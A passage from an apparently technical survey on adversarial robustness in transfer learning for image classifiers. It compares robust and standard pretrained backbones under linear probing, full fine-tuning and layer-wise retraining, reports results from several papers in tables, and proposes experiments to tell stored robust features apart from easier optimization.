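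Both results guarantee limited damage when the features are stable, but neither proves that unstable features make a robust head impossible, because the head might give the unstable ones little weight. The theory therefore does not establish that linear probing needs a robust backbone. The evidence for that is experimental, such as the 0.60% that Hua and colleagues measured after adversarially training a head on a frozen standard Swin-B.

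Full fine-tuning changes $g$, so a sensitivity measured before fine-tuning no longer applies. The inequality still holds for the finished network, but only with a new value of $S$, which may be higher or lower than the old one. Nern and colleagues show both cases for robust backbones trained on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images:

| Backbone pretrained on | S, frozen backbone | S, full fine-tuning | Robust accuracy, linear probing | Robust accuracy, full fine-tuning |
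|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 8.93 | 42.2% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | 15.7 | 12.6 | 15.8% | 38.4% |

Ordinary full fine-tuning removed most of the robustness with the CIFAR-100 backbone but more than doubled it with the ImageNet backbone. The ImageNet backbone was already very sensitive on these images, probably because enlarged CIFAR pictures look so unlike ImageNet photographs. Robustness after full fine-tuning can therefore be higher than with a frozen backbone.

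### Which layers hold the robustness

Resetting and retraining a network a few layers at a time shows more precisely which layers provide robustness than freezing the whole backbone does. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) divided an adversarially trained Wide ResNet into 17 blocks. They reset the last block to random weights and retrained it on unperturbed images from the same dataset, keeping the other blocks frozen. They then repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three and so on. The network stayed robust when they retrained only the final blocks, but robustness dropped suddenly when they retrained earlier blocks too. The earlier layers therefore kept the network robust even when the later ones had been retrained without adversarial examples.

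They also compared frozen robust and standard backbones directly, training only a new linear head on unperturbed images. The ImageNet backbone is a ResNet-50 and the others are Wide ResNets. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Pretraining | Target | Budget | Standard backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.00% | 17.70% |
| Half of the CIFAR-100 classes | The same classes | 8/255 | 0.00% | 25.16% |
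| Half of the CIFAR-100 classes | The other classes | 8/255 | 0.00% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 0.01% | 22.66% |

The robustness in the last column must come from adversarial pretraining, since training on the target task used no attacks. But pretraining provided only limited robustness. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 reached 53.11% at the same 5/255, more than twice the result from the frozen ImageNet backbone. The robustness from pretraining is also partly specific to the pretraining classes, since it was nine points lower on classes the backbone had not learned.

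A more complex head did not make the standard backbone robust. With five hidden layers on top of the frozen ImageNet features, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 seemed to rise to 6.61% under PGD. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the attack had stalled because the network fitted its training data perfectly. An attack with a different loss, which does not have this weakness, lowered robust accuracy back to 0.00%.

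How the head is trained still matters when the backbone is robust. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining only the linear head on unperturbed images can raise clean accuracy noticeably but lowers robustness even more. Shafahi and colleagues saw no such loss when they replaced the final layer. Robust backbones evidently contain features of varying stability, and a head trained without attacks may rely on the less stable ones. This would explain why adversarially training only the head raised Swin-B from 21.91% to 37.30% on CIFAR-10 in Hua and colleagues' experiments.

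Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided ResNet and VGG networks into six modules, then reset and retrained some modules while freezing the others. On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules of a standard network made it robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. Ordinary retraining of just the first two modules of a robust network destroyed its robustness and barely affected its clean accuracy.

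Siddiqui and Breuel then tested every combination of modules in a ResNet-18. Median robust accuracy fell whenever the earliest layers lacked adversarial training, and no set of later modules made up for it. When they moved the cutoff one layer at a time, the benefit accumulated over roughly the first seven layers, with the largest single gain from the first. On ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered, which they think is partly because most of the weights are in the higher modules. Their ImageNet experiments used only one architecture and a one-step attack in training.

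Early layers are important for robustness, even though attacks do more damage in later ones. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) found that features in a standard network were already less robust than those in an adversarially trained one at the second layer, and that the difference grew in higher layers. According to *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023), images of the same class stay better grouped under attack in early layers than in late ones. A small disturbance apparently enters early and grows through the network. Later layers depend on the features they receive, so correcting the early layers prevents damage that later training may be unable to repair.

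These results suggest that frozen standard blocks, the combination missing from Chen and colleagues' grid, would have had low robust accuracy. However, the early layers can also become robust during training on the target task if it has enough data. Siddiqui and Breuel reset those layers to random weights and trained them adversarially on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and the network became robust.

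### How far the network moves from its start

If a robust backbone's value lies in its features, keeping those features intact should help. With ordinary target training it does. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-100 backbone on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with a penalty on the distance between the current features and the original ones:

| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
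|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Backbone frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

The network lost more robustness the more its features were allowed to change. With a penalty of 0.005, it kept as much robustness as the frozen backbone, and its clean accuracy was seven points higher.

The same penalty no longer helps when the target training is adversarial. Liu and colleagues added it to adversarial fine-tuning of a robust ResNet-50 and tuned its weight. It improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256 it slightly raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Continuing to train on some of the pretraining images gave a similar result, and they suspect that both methods keep the network too close to its pretrained weights.

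Liu and colleagues' own method, TWINS, lets the weights move more freely. On three datasets, the weights moved away from the robust starting point faster with TWINS than with plain adversarial training. TWINS also had higher final robust accuracy, by an average of 1.2 points over five datasets. Liu and colleagues describe the robust backbone as a "sub-optimal" starting point that the network needs to escape.

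TWINS preserves one part of the pretrained network, its batch normalization statistics. When Liu and colleagues replaced these with neutral values (a mean of 0 and a spread of 1), the method lost some of its advantage, so the statistics carry useful information. But even the neutral version beat plain adversarial training on clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, which means that part of the benefit must come from how the network trains.

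The distance curves all begin at a robust backbone, so they can't show whether a standard backbone's weights have to change more. Distance between weights is also a crude measure, because multiplying all the weights before a batch normalization layer by the same constant changes the distance but not the layer's output. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) proposes module robust criticality, which avoids this problem. It is the largest increase in adversarial loss that changing one module's weights can cause when the size of the change is limited relative to the size of the weights. If a module has low criticality, its weights can change by some amount without much harm to robustness.

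Full fine-tuning hardly changed the robust backbone's results on Stanford Dogs. Hua and colleagues first adversarially trained a head on the frozen Swin-B, which gave 91.55% clean and 45.45% robust accuracy. They then adversarially trained all the weights and kept the version that did best on held-out images. Clean accuracy was the same, robust accuracy was 45.57%, and the AutoAttack results were identical at both budgets. The dataset's images come from ImageNet, so the backbone already had suitable features. On CIFAR-10, however, the same procedure raised robust accuracy from 37.30% to 60.85%.

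### Stored features or easier optimization

A robust start's advantage has two plausible explanations. The pretrained backbone may already contain features that withstand attack, which the final classifier continues to use. Alternatively, the final features may be learned mostly from the target task, and the robust start may only make them easier to learn through adversarial training.

Some theory supports the view that the robustness comes from features stored in the pretrained backbone. *Feature Purification* (2020) analyzes a simplified network and proves that ordinary training leaves many small components mixed into its weights. These do little harm to clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them, and adversarial training removes them. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) applies the same idea to pretraining and proves that a network can reach good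 clean accuracy without this purification. These results explain what a robust backbone may contain that a standard one lacks, but they don't establish whether adversarial training on the target task could purify a standard backbone just as well.

The experiments with frozen backbones are stronger evidence that robust features exist before target training begins. Freezing has the opposite effect on standard backbones. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned standard ImageNet networks on unperturbed images, freezing part of the network made it less robust than training all of it. A fine-tuned network therefore inherits the robustness or fragility of its backbone, and inherits more of it when part of the backbone is frozen.

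Good evidence also supports the explanation that robust backbones make optimization easier. Ngnawé and colleagues found that standard backbones often learn nothing for many epochs when they face the full perturbation budget from the start. Robust backbones avoid that delay. But easier optimization does not seem to explain the whole advantage. When the researchers increased the perturbation budget gradually, the standard Swin-B matched the robust one's clean accuracy on Aircraft, but its robust accuracy remained far lower.

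The two readings may apply to different tasks. On CIFAR-10, the near-tie in Chen and colleagues' grid suggests that the features stored in the backbone matter little when target training uses 50,000 images. They probably matter much more on small datasets. Shafahi and colleagues started from a robust ImageNet backbone and varied the number of CIFAR-100 images per class. Training a new head on unperturbed images gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning when there were very few images, but lower robust accuracy when there were more.

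Experiments on small datasets do not settle which stage the robustness comes from, however, because researchers usually fix the number of epochs, so a network trained on fewer images also gets fewer weight updates. Pretrained features would be more valuable when images are scarce, but any starting point that trains quickly would have an advantage when there are few updates.

An experiment could separate these two effects by adversarially fine-tuning a matched pair of robust and standard backbones on one target task, in three ways:

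| Target images | Epochs | Images processed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 500,000 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 500,000 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 5,000,000 |

The top two rows have the same number of updates. If the robust start's lead is much larger with 5,000 images than with 50,000, the robust start is supplying features that the model cannot learn from the smaller dataset. If the lead is the same in both and disappears in the longer training run on 50,000 images, the advantage comes from optimization. Each run would need its own learning-rate search and early stopping, since training for 100 epochs on 5,000 images risks robust overfitting.

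A second test would be to record the adversarial loss on the training images. If the standard backbone reaches the same training loss as the robust one but does worse on attacked test images, the gap comes from worse features rather than from an optimization problem. Another useful comparison would start from a robust backbone whose weights have been shuffled at random within each layer. Shuffling keeps the overall scale of the weights but destroys the features, so any advantage that remains cannot come from the features.
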